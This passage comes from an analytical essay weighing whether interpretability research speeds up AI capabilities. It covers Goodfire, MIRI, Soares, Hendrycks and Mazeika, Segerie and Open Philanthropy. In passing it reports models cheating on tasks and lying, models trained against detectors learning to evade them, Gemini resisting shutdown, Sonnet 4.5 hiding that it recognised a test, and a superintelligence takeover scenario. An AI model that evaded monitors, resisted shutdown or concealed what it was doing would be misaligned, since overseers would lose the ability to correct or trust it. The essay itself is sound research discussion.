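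Outside the labs, Satya Benson asked in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (February 2026) whether choosing among labelled parts of the gradient avoids the problem. The commenter JBlack thought it would only if developers understood every part correctly, and that because they don't, the training pressure would shift to the parts they misunderstand. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gave a qualified defence of training on interpretability. He argued that people feel compassion when they only believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system apparently responds to something inside the brain's own model of the world, yet compassion doesn't wear off with age. He thought AI might have something similar, but that this would require a theory of which arrangements are safe, which he did not expect work like Goodfire's to produce.

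I find the case for small-scale research stronger than the case against it, because both sides rely on guesses that experiments could test.

Nanda thought labs were unlikely to use the results too soon because changing a frontier lab's training systems would be a "massive pain". One commenter disagreed, estimating that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days. Another expected labs to adopt any useful method until somebody proved that it taught models to hide things, when labs should have to prove that it doesn't.

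### Losing a monitor and adding capabilities

The danger that training ruins a detector, leaving developers unable to see what a model is doing, is separate from capability spillover. A method can cause either problem without the other, and Nanda's examples include both kinds.

| Use of internals in training | Danger to monitoring | Likely gain in capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Making a model write tidier code | Low, in Nanda's view | Some |
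| Penalising signs of deception | High | Little |
| Stopping a model from cheating on its training tasks | Possibly high | Some |

Nanda guessed that using these techniques purely for capabilities would do much less damage to auditing than using them to make a model safe. Training a model to write better code, or to adapt to a user's language and culture, seemed "pretty chill" to him. He would expect to learn useful things about safety even from pure capabilities research. Someone worried mainly about spillover into capabilities would consider the capabilities projects worse than the safety ones.

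Fear of losing a monitor has led people to hold back, at least in what they say they will do. OpenAI's advice about written reasoning and Amodei's warning about production models both come from this fear. McGrath said he would endorse using his own methods in a frontier training run only with a strong solution for keeping an independent test. Nanda was wary of retraining a probe repeatedly during training, because this pushes the model towards representations that no probe can read. These limits apply to particular methods and to their use in the largest models, and Nanda, Goodfire and others carried on with the research.

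Concern about capabilities spillover led to much less restraint. One critic objected to Goodfire helping frontier companies train their models, but his stated reason was the need for a held-out test. McGrath's promise not to work on self-improving superintelligence does respond to a worry about capabilities, but Goodfire said it had never intended to do that work.

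## MIRI: in favour of understanding AI, worried about what success would bring

The argument over Goodfire was mostly about losing a monitor. Three years earlier, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had raised a different problem. He supported interpretability research but argued that if it worked, it would also make AI more capable, probably before it made AI safe.

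MIRI is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. For much of its history, its staff worked on the mathematics of how a highly capable AI would reason. MIRI now mainly urges governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Why MIRI expects superintelligence to be lethal

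Four members of MIRI's governance team summarise the argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They point out that training sets a model's parameters, so nobody writes its goals or can edit the parameters by hand to give it different goals. Yet models are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks. Developers also struggle to control their current models, which cheat on tasks and lie to users.

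If an AI far smarter than people pursued a goal that did not specifically include human survival, it might kill people to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of something else it was doing. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only once an AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Developers could then not learn by trial and error, which is how engineers usually learn.

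The argument is a good reason not to trust a superintelligence built this way, but it does not show how likely the worst outcome is. Scher and colleagues accept that experts disagree, and argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the same proposal calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" of building superintelligence with present methods.

Interpretability matters to this argument because much of it rests on how little researchers understand about what happens inside AI models. Scher and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes find and activate features inside a model, but still don't understand most of what happens there. If researchers could see what a model was trying to do, one of MIRI's main reasons for expecting disaster would weaken.

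### Soares's case for closing the research later

Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, reasoned as follows.

1. Interpretability is some of the best research that many people can advance in small steps to improve humanity's chances.
2. A better understanding of modern AI systems could plausibly also help capabilities researchers a great deal.
3. The field was probably not close to such findings in 2023, and it needed to grow, which secrecy would hinder.
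4. If the field succeeds enough to matter strategically, it will start to find serious capability improvements "before it saves us".
5. Researchers will therefore need to start working privately before that point.

Soares accepted that secrecy hampers research, and that publishing could in principle both hasten powerful AI and improve the odds of surviving it, though he doubted that it does both in practice. He had no good solution and left the trade-off to the researchers. He mostly wanted it to remain acceptable to say that there are reasons to keep even interpretability research private.

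To reduce the drawbacks of secrecy, he proposed a network of people from different organisations who would share findings freely with each other and commit not to use them to push the capabilities frontier. He also wrote that anyone who wants AI researchers to keep their insights private should start with the people who publish direct capabilities work, long before turning to interpretability.

### Would capability gains come first?

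The argument depends on the order of events in step 4. If interpretability became good enough for safety before it offered much to capabilities researchers, the field could publish everything until then.

The order alone does not settle whether closing is worthwhile, because closing also slows the safety work. Suppose that interpretability would be good enough in *S* years if researchers published everything, and that dangerous AI would arrive in *T* years if nobody used their findings to build it. Publishing brings dangerous AI forward by *x* years, and secrecy delays the safety work by *d* years. The time to spare is

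(*T* − *x*) − *S* with open research, and *T* − (*S* + *d*) with closed research.

Closed research is better only if *x* is greater than *d*. With invented values of 10 for *S*, 12 for *T* and 3 for *x*, open research comes a year too late. If secrecy delays the work by one year, closed research is ready with a year to spare. If secrecy delays it by four years, closed research comes two years too late, which is worse than publishing. The inequality fits both parts of Soares's advice. In 2023 he thought *x* was small, so there was little reason to accept the delay that secrecy causes. He expected *x* to grow, and a closed network whose members share freely with each other is a way to keep *d* small.

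Soares explained more clearly why he expected capability gains to come first in a later post, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He called mechanistic interpretability "an important foundation stone" for a future science of artificial minds, but listed the entanglement of alignment and capabilities among his obstacles. He predicted that anyone who saw in detail how a language model works would be horrified by a mess of coincidences and hacks. He argued that sorting out the mess so that people could aim the system would also make it more capable, by removing inefficiencies and errors.

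Another reason to expect this order is that capabilities researchers can use a partial or even mistaken idea about how a network works, since they can train a model on it and see whether the score rises. They need only one idea that works. Someone who wants to rule out deception needs to understand nearly all of a model's relevant behaviour, as Nanda found, and has no score to show whether they have missed something. The Hyena architecture, whose designers cited Anthropic's work on small language models, is an example of how little understanding a designer may need.

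One weakness of the mess argument is that a person may understand a tangled system without being able to untangle it, and training may already have found a better arrangement than a human engineer would. In that case, understanding would help auditors more than builders, a possibility Olah allowed for in 2019.

Some commenters doubted that gains had appeared. One wrote below Soares's post that only two papers, both recent and from the same lab, had turned interpretability results into advances for language models, and that most progress, apart from scale, had come from trying changes to architectures and keeping what worked. But the commenter had become less sure after a conversation with Oliver Habryka and others. Trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, so labs may look for cheaper sources of ideas, and interpretability is an obvious one.

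A year and a half later, in a 2024 forum discussion of the question, *a rocket interpretability analogy*, another commenter thought nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened anyway. The commenter also warned against treating a paper that introduces a technique as the main evidence that the technique is any good.

These observations are compatible with Soares's claim, since he did not expect serious gains so early. A lack of spillover would count against the claim only if interpretability had meanwhile become good enough for safety, and it had not. The probes on Gemini and the audit of Sonnet 4.5 are useful, but Soares was writing about success large enough to change humanity's prospects. Goodfire's use of probes to halve hallucinations is mild evidence in his favour, because it helped train a better product when nobody could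 yet certify that a model was honest, but it is not the serious advance he predicted.

The claim is therefore plausible but untested. It would be false if, for example, Amodei's "MRI for AI" were developed while model-builders were still ignoring what interpretability researchers knew.

### Would a closed network work?

The strongest case for openness in the discussion was about *d*. One commenter argued that people underestimate the downside of secrecy because they picture interpretability as a theory that somebody will complete with one big insight. The commenter saw it as partly a set of tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and change them. They gave cars, guns and open-source software such as PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, as comparisons.

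The commenter expected good public tools to increase capabilities. But if, five years on, capabilities were six months further ahead and everyone was looking inside their models, that seemed better to the commenter than a world without the tools. In the terms used above, the commenter put *x* at half a year and thought *d* was much larger. Both numbers are guesses, and the benefit depends on people using the tools to find dangerous behaviour, not just to fix bugs.

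Another commenter wanted researchers to "go dark" once they felt they were making real progress. They would work under legal or honour-based non-disclosure agreements, with central lists of trusted people and shared security rules. The commenter wanted somebody to start testing these arrangements immediately and accepted that they would make research less efficient. MIRI had already stopped publishing its own research by default in 2018.

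Another difficulty is that the people most likely to join a network and hold back are those who worry about spillover. One commenter concluded that the fastest AI progress would then come from teams that like to share and believe capable systems will turn out aligned. This is a fair objection to general restraint by cautious people, but it matters less for a network whose members have insights that others lack.

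The network has an advantage over not publishing, because the members' promise would also cover their own labs' models. Many interpretability researchers would find that promise hard to keep, because they work for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which also build frontier models. Soares did not say who would admit members, how anyone would detect a breach or what would happen to someone whose employer wanted the result. The promise would come into force only after the discovery, so he was asking people to do the same research but handle the results differently.

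### The request to stop advancing capabilities

Soares made his more urgent demand in May 2023, in *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*. He called pushing the frontier "highly anti-social" and asked those who do it deliberately, for its own sake, to stop. He suggested trying to work out why modern AI systems perform as well as they do, preferably inside a network of the kind he had proposed. He did not want a permanent stop, because he thought building AGI was eventually imperative, but he thought that building it without understanding would kill everyone.

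So he recommended interpretability as an alternative to capabilities research. He also exempted people who do alignment work and "mournfully" cause some spillover as an unwanted side effect.

A commenter asked how to judge work with such side effects, and described a plan that might bring AGI closer but might also take the world a tenth of the way to aligned AGI. The plan also had a 20% chance of buying time by giving regulators clear evidence of danger. Soares did not calculate whether the plan was worthwhile. He replied that much alignment research is potentially entangled with capabilities and may become more so, and that some people make trade-offs he would not make, but that his request was not meant for them. Another reader objected that this gave people an easy excuse, since someone who wants to do capabilities research can call it alignment. Soares had granted that some would do so,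 but still thought it worth asking the many who don't claim their work is alignment.

Another commenter replied that the two kinds of research cannot be separated, using interpretability as an example. Programmers in fields such as computer graphics rely on debugging tools, the commenter wrote, and interpretability tools that did the same for neural networks could "dramatically accelerate progress". The commenter gave similar examples from neuroscience and research on curiosity, and thought that insisting on a clean separation would leave only approaches too narrow to matter in the time available.

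A critic asked for one substantial capabilities advance that interpretability had decisively influenced. The critic thought there had been almost no spillover, and that researchers could separate interpretability from capabilities with the kind of measurements Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended. Somebody then named Hyena. This disagreement weakens Soares's request less than it seems to. Even if debugging tools speed up AI, a person who moves from designing frontier models to interpretability has probably still reduced the acceleration, unless the tools help capabilities more than that person's old job did. The Hyena example does weaken the idea that interpretability is a safe field to move into, but Soares never claimed that it was.

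### Yudkowsky's doubts that interpretability would be enough

Yudkowsky's main complaint has been that interpretability will not be ready or sufficient. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, which MIRI published in 2021, he predicted that Olah would get far too little done, far too late. He expected that when people faced a dangerous AGI, researchers would be able to show an interesting pattern in one layer of the network, but not whether the AGI was plotting to kill them. In the same passage he praised Olah as exceptional in the field because his work was at least on a path to something important.

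His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* added reasons why better tools might not help.

- A lab that discovers dangerous plans in its model may refuse to run it, but another lab can build a similar model a couple of years later.
- Training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to evade the detector, as Goodfire's critics later warned.
- An AI's concepts may be so alien that people would not understand them even if they could read the numbers.

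The point about a second lab is the most important of these because it holds even if interpretability works perfectly. Anthropic partly answered it in 2023, when it said that evidence of danger could persuade governments and other developers to stop. But somebody has to be able to act on that evidence. In his 2023 *Time* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky argued that six months would not be nearly enough time to prepare. Reaching present capabilities had taken more than 60 years, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long.

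Soares shares much of this doubt. In an online comment, he wrote that he expected developers who realised they had dangerous capabilities to either train against their transparency tools and carry on, or slow down and take another route. He preferred to put hard limits on capabilities straight away.

Doubting that interpretability will save anyone is different from fearing that it will speed things up, and the two lead to different advice.

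| | Interpretability adds little to capabilities | Interpretability adds a lot to capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **It could be enough for safety** | Expand it and publish | Expand it, but restrict who uses the findings |
| **It will not be enough** | Do it only if nothing better needs the people | Limit it, or halt AI development first |

Yudkowsky's complaint about timing belongs in the bottom row, where interpretability does too little for safety, and implies nothing about spillover. If anything, research that achieves far too little is also less likely to help capabilities researchers much. Soares's post is about the right-hand column, where the research does advance capabilities, and applies only if the field does well. The worst case is the bottom right, where interpretability helps people build stronger models but never gets far enough to make them safe. Soares's expected order of events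 makes this possible, since dangerous AI could arrive after interpretability starts to advance capabilities and before it can make models safe.

In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that interpretability was a poor way to catch deception and that using it successfully for safety would probably help capabilities too. Someone who accepts both claims has a strong reason to choose other research, but Soares did not recommend doing so.

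### What MIRI did with its own money and staff

MIRI has not run a large programme of mechanistic interpretability. Its closest project was the Visible Thoughts Project, which it announced in November 2021. MIRI wanted to train a language model to write down readable thoughts as it ran a text adventure game. It offered $200,000 in prizes for the first transcripts annotated with thoughts, and set aside another $1 million for anyone who could produce them at scale.

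This was not strictly interpretability, but MIRI hoped it would make models easier to understand. MIRI noted in the announcement that the training might also make them more capable, which was not the goal.

MIRI therefore recognised the chance of spillover before the work began and funded the work anyway. To improve performance, companies later built reasoning models that write out their thoughts in a similar way, but nothing suggests that they got the idea from MIRI's project. Still, the organisation most worried about advanced AI accepted a risk of spillover when it thought that a project could make models more transparent.

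MIRI's larger change of direction came later, when its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, put policy and public communication ahead of research in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI would still support technical alignment research but had become more pessimistic that this work could succeed in time unless policy gave the field more years. The change follows from Yudkowsky's doubt about timing, which applies to all alignment research, not only interpretability. Bourgon did not give spillover as the reason.

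By 2025 MIRI had a governance team working on how to gain those years. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which introduced the team's research agenda, favoured building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI internationally, and using it for a coordinated halt. The agenda itself predicted that the activities allowed during a halt would expand as people came to understand AI better. Interpretability would therefore have an important role during a halt.

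### Interpretability under MIRI's proposed halt

Members of the US Congress and others had asked MIRI which laws would help, according to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version published alongside the 2025 book, would let member states contribute voluntarily to safety research, including interpretability and alignment. It would also restrict research into better methods for creating frontier models.

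Scher and colleagues revised the proposal in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors runs above 10²². Members would have to keep every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, in a monitored facility.

Limits on hardware would not last if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. To keep the same control, the coalition would have to lower its limit from 16 H100 chips to less than two after two years, and to about a fifth of a chip, roughly the power of a good home computer, after four. A single discovery can have a similar effect. By the same estimate, the transformer architecture cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which would take the limit from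 16 chips to about two.

This makes spillover matter more during a halt than it does today. A better architecture from interpretability would now add to a field that is already moving fast, with companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips. During a halt, the same discovery could let people whom no inspector is watching train dangerous models.

Article VIII of the agreement deals with this by restricting research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. The coalition would either monitor such research or ban it, and members could not fund, teach or publish banned work. The article does not list interpretability, but its text suggests the following treatment of work described in earlier sections. MIRI has not ruled on these cases.

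| Work | Likely treatment under Article VIII |
|---|---|
| Reading a model's activations with a probe or SAE | Unrestricted |
| OpenAI's training of models with very few connections | Probably unrestricted while it makes models less capable |
| An architecture inspired by interpretability, such as Hyena | Restricted if it greatly reduces the computation needed |
| Goodfire's methods for choosing what a model learns | Restricted if they deliver the gains in scaling that McGrath expects |

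This would sort projects by their effects, whereas Anthropic's 2023 categories sort them by purpose. A safety motive would not exempt a project, and a project that doesn't affect frontier capabilities would not need one.

The difficulty is that researchers don't know the effects of their work beforehand. The article covers training methods that "would significantly increase" capabilities, but in their notes Scher and colleagues write that a ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or cheaper to train. The difference between "would" and "might" is very large for interpretability because, by Soares's reasoning, successfully reverse-engineering a language model might well make AI both more capable and cheaper to train. A strict reading of the notes would allow the coalition to ban research that the 2025 treaty draft invited governments to fund, while a loose reading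 would let through a study whose first useful result was a better architecture.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the treaty, MIRI's Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. A critic of the agreement called a research ban a mistake, arguing that if alignment turned out to be solvable sooner than MIRI fears, accelerating alignment research in the meantime might matter a lot.

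*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) listed 28 ways governments might enforce such restrictions, from whistleblower rewards to AI systems that check a lab's code, but left open which research to restrict. Monitoring chips would catch only part of the research, since about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. Much interpretability research needs little computing power, so it would be especially hard to monitor this way.

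Other methods on Scher's list fit it better. Researchers whose permitted work resembles banned work would have to register their plans for review before starting and submit their results for review before publishing. Unlike Soares's network, registration would have someone other than the researchers consider spillover before the experiments began. The reviewers would need a rule for projects that might help both safety and capabilities, and Scher does not propose one.

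## Those who want spillover to be an explicit criterion

Scher's reviewers would need a way to compare a project's effects on safety and on capabilities. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who later worked together at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, proposed one in 2022 for safety researchers to apply to their own projects. In 2023 other writers weighed interpretability in a similar way, and some concluded that fewer people should work on it.

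### Measuring safety against general ability

Stronger models often do better on safety tests even when nobody has worked on safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask safety researchers to improve safety by more than ordinary progress would have improved it. Their idea is easy to put into symbols. Suppose that among ordinary models each extra point of accuracy brings β extra points on a safety test. If a new method raises the safety score by Δs and accuracy by Δa, its contribution beyond the ordinary trend is

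Δs − βΔa.

If β were 0.5, a method that adds 6 points of safety and 8 of accuracy would contribute 2 points. A method that adds 4 points of safety and doesn't affect accuracy would contribute 4, making it the better safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise cautious researchers to leave general ability almost unchanged.

Often this means choosing a narrower goal. A developer can make a model more truthful by making it more accurate, more honest, or better at judging its own uncertainty. Accuracy is a general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend working on the other two. They are also wary of training models on users' preferences, because users prefer smarter models. One of their examples is training language models with human feedback, which Anthropic counted as safety research.

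Hendrycks and Mazeika also disagree with Anthropic about frontier models. Olah had argued that safety research needs the largest models and that waiting for others to build them delays the work by years. They reply that many neglected safety problems don't need stronger models, and that plenty of other people are advancing capabilities, so safety researchers can use the results when they arrive. They also doubt that a well-meaning lab could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field, and think the money would do more good in safety research. They don't say how much the delay would set back safety research, which is the main point in Olah's argument.

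They wrote a 15-question questionnaire for papers whose effects are hard to measure. Six of the questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities. One asks the author to explain how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, and another asks how it might speed up general capabilities. The other four are boxes to tick if the work shows signs of spillover.

An earlier question is whether the approach trades off strongly against capabilities or economic value, because companies under pressure from competitors would then be unlikely to adopt it. OpenAI's models with very few connections would probably get a tick on that question. The questionnaire therefore flags both methods that add capability and methods that greatly reduce it. It produces no total, and according to its instructions no single answer is decisive.

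Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the questionnaire for five published papers, two of them their own, and the examples show how much they left to judgement. One of their own papers tests whether AI agents behave morally in text adventure games. To run the experiments faster, the team modified a widely used software library to generate text more efficiently. They wrote that this "contributes to general capabilities research", and efficiency is on the list for the general capabilities box, but they left the box empty. They reasoned that similar tools already existed, so the change made little difference.

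Another example was a paper on training image classifiers to resist deliberately misleading inputs. Other researchers had since used a related technique to improve language models. Hendrycks and Mazeika left the boxes empty again, partly because that later work was not part of the paper. If an interpretability paper is judged the same way, an architecture that somebody else bases on it won't count.

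### A low rating for transparency, but not because of spillover

Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, listed research areas and discussed the likely spillover from each. Their "transparency" area covers interpretability research, which aims to clarify the inner workings of models. They gave each area up to three dots for importance, for neglectedness (how few people work on it) and for tractability (how much progress more work would bring).

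Transparency received three dots for importance but only one for each of the other two factors. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave it the same dots in their own table of 12 problems, and recommended that researchers base their choice of problem on the product of the three factors. For transparency this is 3 × 1 × 1 = 3, the lowest on the list. Honest AI, which includes finding out what a model believes from its internal activity, scores 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. A probe for lies could therefore rank near the bottom or at the top, depending on whether its inventor classed it as transparency or honest AI.

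They also warned that these ratings suit individual researchers but not grant-makers. If every funder left a field because it was crowded, the field would soon be neglected.

Spillover is not one of the three factors. Woodside and Hendrycks wrote that transparency was "not having any impact on capabilities research". They thought this was because its findings had not helped anyone see how to improve models. They noted that some approaches could have spillover if transparency meant anything that improves people's understanding of models. Their example was the study of scaling laws, which describe how performance changes with a model's size, data and computing power, but they excluded this work from transparency.

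Transparency thus scored well on spillover for much the same reason it scored poorly on tractability, and better tools would put both scores in doubt. Woodside and Hendrycks wrote that if work in any new area of safety research seems to be feeding into general capabilities, people should discourage it. They did not say how strong the signs should be, or who should look for them.

The tractability rating is somewhat out of date. One of their complaints was that researchers had tried and failed to find functions that someone else had hidden in a model. Teams at Anthropic have since found such functions, some of them with interpretability tools.

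Hendrycks had already given interpretability a small place in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda he wrote with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, which has no general call for interpretability. Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, that he and his co-authors preferred specific problems related to transparency that were "more tractable and neglected", such as making models honest and detecting hidden functions. He did not mention spillover, so the lack of a general call is evidence that he doubted the field's prospects, not that he feared its success.

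He made the same argument in 2025, when he welcomed Google DeepMind's pivot because he thought the old approach had failed. The best-known advocate of measuring spillover has mostly criticised mechanistic interpretability for achieving too little.

### Rules of thumb from 2023

Two essays posted on forums in 2023 gave spillover as a reason for interpretability researchers to change their projects. The first, an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest, called interpretability work dangerous if it makes an AI system more capable without making it better aligned with human goals, and offered rules of thumb based on this idea.

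- Work is dangerous if it gives a sharper picture of an AI's thinking but no reliable way to change that thinking.
- Work is dangerous if it makes powerful models easier or cheaper to train.
- Work is less dangerous if it helps people steer a model's behaviour.
- Work is less dangerous if it makes a model that people rely on safer but less powerful or less general.

The rule about cheaper training is hard to dispute, but the one about sharper pictures is odd. A probe that detects requests for cyberattacks would fail it, because a probe only reads activations. Nobody has explained how such a probe would make a model more capable. The rule about steering is too lenient. Better control can make a product more useful, and Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire lists following clear instructions as a general capability, so a technique that makes a model more obedient would pass the essay's test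 but fail theirs.

A commenter pointed out that the definition involves weighing capabilities against alignment, while the rules sort projects by type, and asked which the author meant. The author replied that the two agree because most interpretability work makes it more efficient to train or use powerful models. But the rules were supposed to help people check that claim.

To show that the danger is hard to avoid, the essay described a hypothetical lab that does only interpretability research and never publishes its results. If the lab studies the newest models, it learns things that could strengthen them, but if it studies only toy models, it may learn nothing useful. The companies that need its results get no safety benefit if it keeps them entirely secret, but if it shares them with a few trusted companies, those companies can use them for capabilities.

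The dilemma is real, but it doesn't establish how large the harm is. The author looked for signs of harm and found that companies often ignored interpretability or got little use from it. This weakens the essay's conclusion that most such work probably increases the risk of catastrophe.

The second essay presented the choice as a trade-off between risk and reward. Its main example of risk was Chinchilla, a DeepMind study of how a model's size should grow with the computing power available for training. DeepMind used the result to train a model that beat its competitors. The result is a scaling law, and Woodside and Hendrycks had excluded scaling laws from transparency. Researchers can find such laws by training many models and comparing their scores, without looking inside them. The example shows that understanding AI can speed up its development, but it is weak evidence about interpretability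 in the narrower sense.

The essay was more persuasive about AI systems that interpret themselves. OpenAI had just used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. The essay warned that a model that could explain its own neurons and write code might improve itself quickly. It therefore favoured tools that help people, rather than AI systems, understand AI.

A reader who liked this advice still doubted that anyone could follow it, because work on using machines to interpret machines was well under way. The reader also disputed that every slowdown in capabilities helps safety, since a somewhat more capable model that people can understand may be easier to control than a weaker one that they can't. Contrary to the advice, Google DeepMind's team has since listed AI agents that do interpretability research among its priorities.

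### Segerie's two arguments

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught at AI safety bootcamps, made the longest case against the field in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Most of the essay argues that interpretability is not very useful. Segerie thought researchers could achieve almost any of its goals more directly by other means.

Segerie mainly criticised the hope that interpretability would catch deceptive models. Evan Hubinger had ranked interpretability tools in eight levels, of which only the top two would help against deception, and Segerie judged that the field had reached the second level from the bottom. He also doubted that a list of a model's features would reveal danger, because a feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognising dangerous weapons. He preferred to keep models reasoning in plain English,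 so that people could read their plans.

Later evidence is mixed. Rajamanoharan explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading its reasoning and rewording its instructions, as Segerie would have expected. But Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic had to examine the model's internals to find this out.

Segerie thought an interpretability insight would usually be easier to use for capabilities than for safety, because engineers can measure speed and accuracy but have no clear measure of safety. If researchers found that a network consisted of separate modules, for instance, engineers could use this to run it with less computation. As examples of spillover, he cited architectures inspired by induction heads and a method for speeding up language models. He added that a readable computer program equivalent to GPT-4 would itself be dangerous, since people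 could optimise it in many new ways. He also suspected that beautifully presented interpretability research had drawn people into machine learning who went on to work on capabilities.

The two arguments are in tension, because if interpretability will never explain much, nobody will write the readable version of GPT-4. Both can hold only if partial understanding is enough for an engineer but too little for an auditor. That is plausible. Segerie's point about measurement is a good reason to believe it, but his examples of success don't support it.

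His recommendation rests on opportunity costs and does not depend on spillover. He wrote that "Interp is not such a bad egg, but opportunity costs can be huge". At the end of one training programme in 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were on interpretability, and he wanted more people to work on governance and other technical problems.

In the discussion of *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, the safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that people cannot foresee what a scientific breakthrough will make possible, just as nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. Segerie replied that this would justify any research at all, and that somebody still has to weigh the good against the bad. Ngo's point is a serious problem for anyone who wants to score projects in advance, but it applies as much to how interpretability will help capabilities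 as to how it will help safety.

Segerie later reviewed his own essay and wrote that some of its claims were now incorrect. SAEs and representation engineering had made him more hopeful about the field, but he still stood by the essay's advice on priorities. Google DeepMind's team has since cut back its SAE research, so part of his reason for optimism now looks weaker.

### One project put through the questions

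Anthropic's 2022 study of induction heads is a good test of the questionnaire, because people now know some of what followed. The researchers found that induction heads appear in small language models at the same point in training that the models suddenly become good at continuing patterns.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's two measurements, Δs and Δa, are both zero for this study, and so is the contribution calculated from them. The study did not change the models, so their accuracy stayed the same, and its result was an explanation, so it had no safety score to improve. Only the written questions can still be used to assess it.

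The first question is how the work improves safety more than capabilities. A researcher could reasonably answer that people must know how models learn from text before they can audit them, but that answer gives no quantity to compare. The second question is how the work might speed up capabilities. A careful researcher in 2022 could have guessed that somebody would design an architecture that does the same job with less compute. This question works well because it brings the right possibility to mind, but the tick boxes are harder to answer.

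| Tick the box if the work... | Reason to leave it empty | Reason to tick it |
|---|---|---|
| advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study | The study explained a skill and did not improve it | Learning from text in the input is a central topic in capabilities research |
| helps research towards general goals such as prediction or efficiency | No model became better or cheaper during the study | Designers of later architectures drew on induction heads |
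| concerns a skill that general intelligence predicts in people | The researchers were not training the skill | Intelligence tests often ask people to continue a pattern |
| advances safety along with other capabilities or the study of AI | It added no capability | All interpretability advances the study of AI |

On a literal reading, every interpretability project would tick the last box, so it does not help to distinguish between them. Whether to tick the box about general goals depends on whose example one follows. Hendrycks and Mazeika ignored a speed-up in their own paper because it made little difference, and ignored other people's later use of the image classifier paper, so by their standards the box stays empty even now.

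Someone who wanted a number would have to estimate three things: the chance *p* that somebody builds on the finding, the number of months *m* by which the resulting advance would bring forward more powerful AI, and the share *u* of that gain that would not have come anyway. The expected acceleration is

*p* × *m* × *u*.

An optimist might say 5%, one month and 10%, which gives 0.005 months, or less than four hours. A pessimist might say 50%, six months and 50%, which gives 1.5 months. The second result is 300 times the first, though neither set of guesses is absurd. The safety benefit needs similar guesses, so two honest reviewers could easily disagree about whether the project did more good than harm.

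The method works much better for projects that train a model. Casademunt and Juang, who deleted unwanted concepts during training, could compare ordinary benchmark scores with and without their technique to see whether it made the model more capable. The benchmarks would still not show whether another team could use the technique for something else.

### Who uses the questions

*Representation Engineering* includes a completed questionnaire, but Hendrycks and Mazeika, who invented the questionnaire, co-wrote the paper. That is evidence that they use it, but not that anyone else does.

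The companies mention no such score when they explain how they choose interpretability work. Anthropic came closest when it weighed acceleration, but that was to decide what to release.

A funder could apply the questions more easily than a lab, because it reads proposals before the work starts and can compare them. Open Philanthropy left capabilities out of its criteria for interpretability in 2021. It could easily have heard the argument for including them later, since it was funding Hendrycks's fellowship when he and Mazeika published their method.

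## Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving: three funding calls compared

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, finds some of the safety research it funds through requests for proposals (RFPs), public calls for grant applications with written criteria. In its 2021 and 2025 calls, which covered interpretability, it asked applicants how their work would reduce risk, but not whether the work might speed up AI. Its staff did ask dozens of experts that question in 2023, before launching two calls on measuring what language models can do.

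### The 2021 call and Olah's criteria

In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, better use of human feedback in training, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years. Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead, who ran the call, feared that AI systems more capable than people would acquire goals nobody intended and take control. They also worried that companies and armies would be tempted to use such systems anyway if they were cheaper to build than safe ones. They therefore wanted research that makes it "easier to create powerful systems that we are highly certain have desirable objectives".

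A funder with that aim has little reason to object when safety research also makes models work better. A safe system may lose to an unsafe one that costs less or performs better, so some gain in performance could help the safe system compete.

Applicants described the steps of their project, the result they hoped for, and its impact, meaning how the result would help avoid the failures Open Philanthropy feared or otherwise make an AI takeover less likely. Open Philanthropy promised to examine this last explanation critically, but did not ask about possible harms there. It could have done so with one extra question, like the one Hendrycks and Mazeika put in their questionnaire the following year.

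Chris Olah, by then at Anthropic, set six criteria for the interpretability proposals in the brief that Bergal and Beckstead published:

- The research should translate a network's parameters into algorithms that people can understand.
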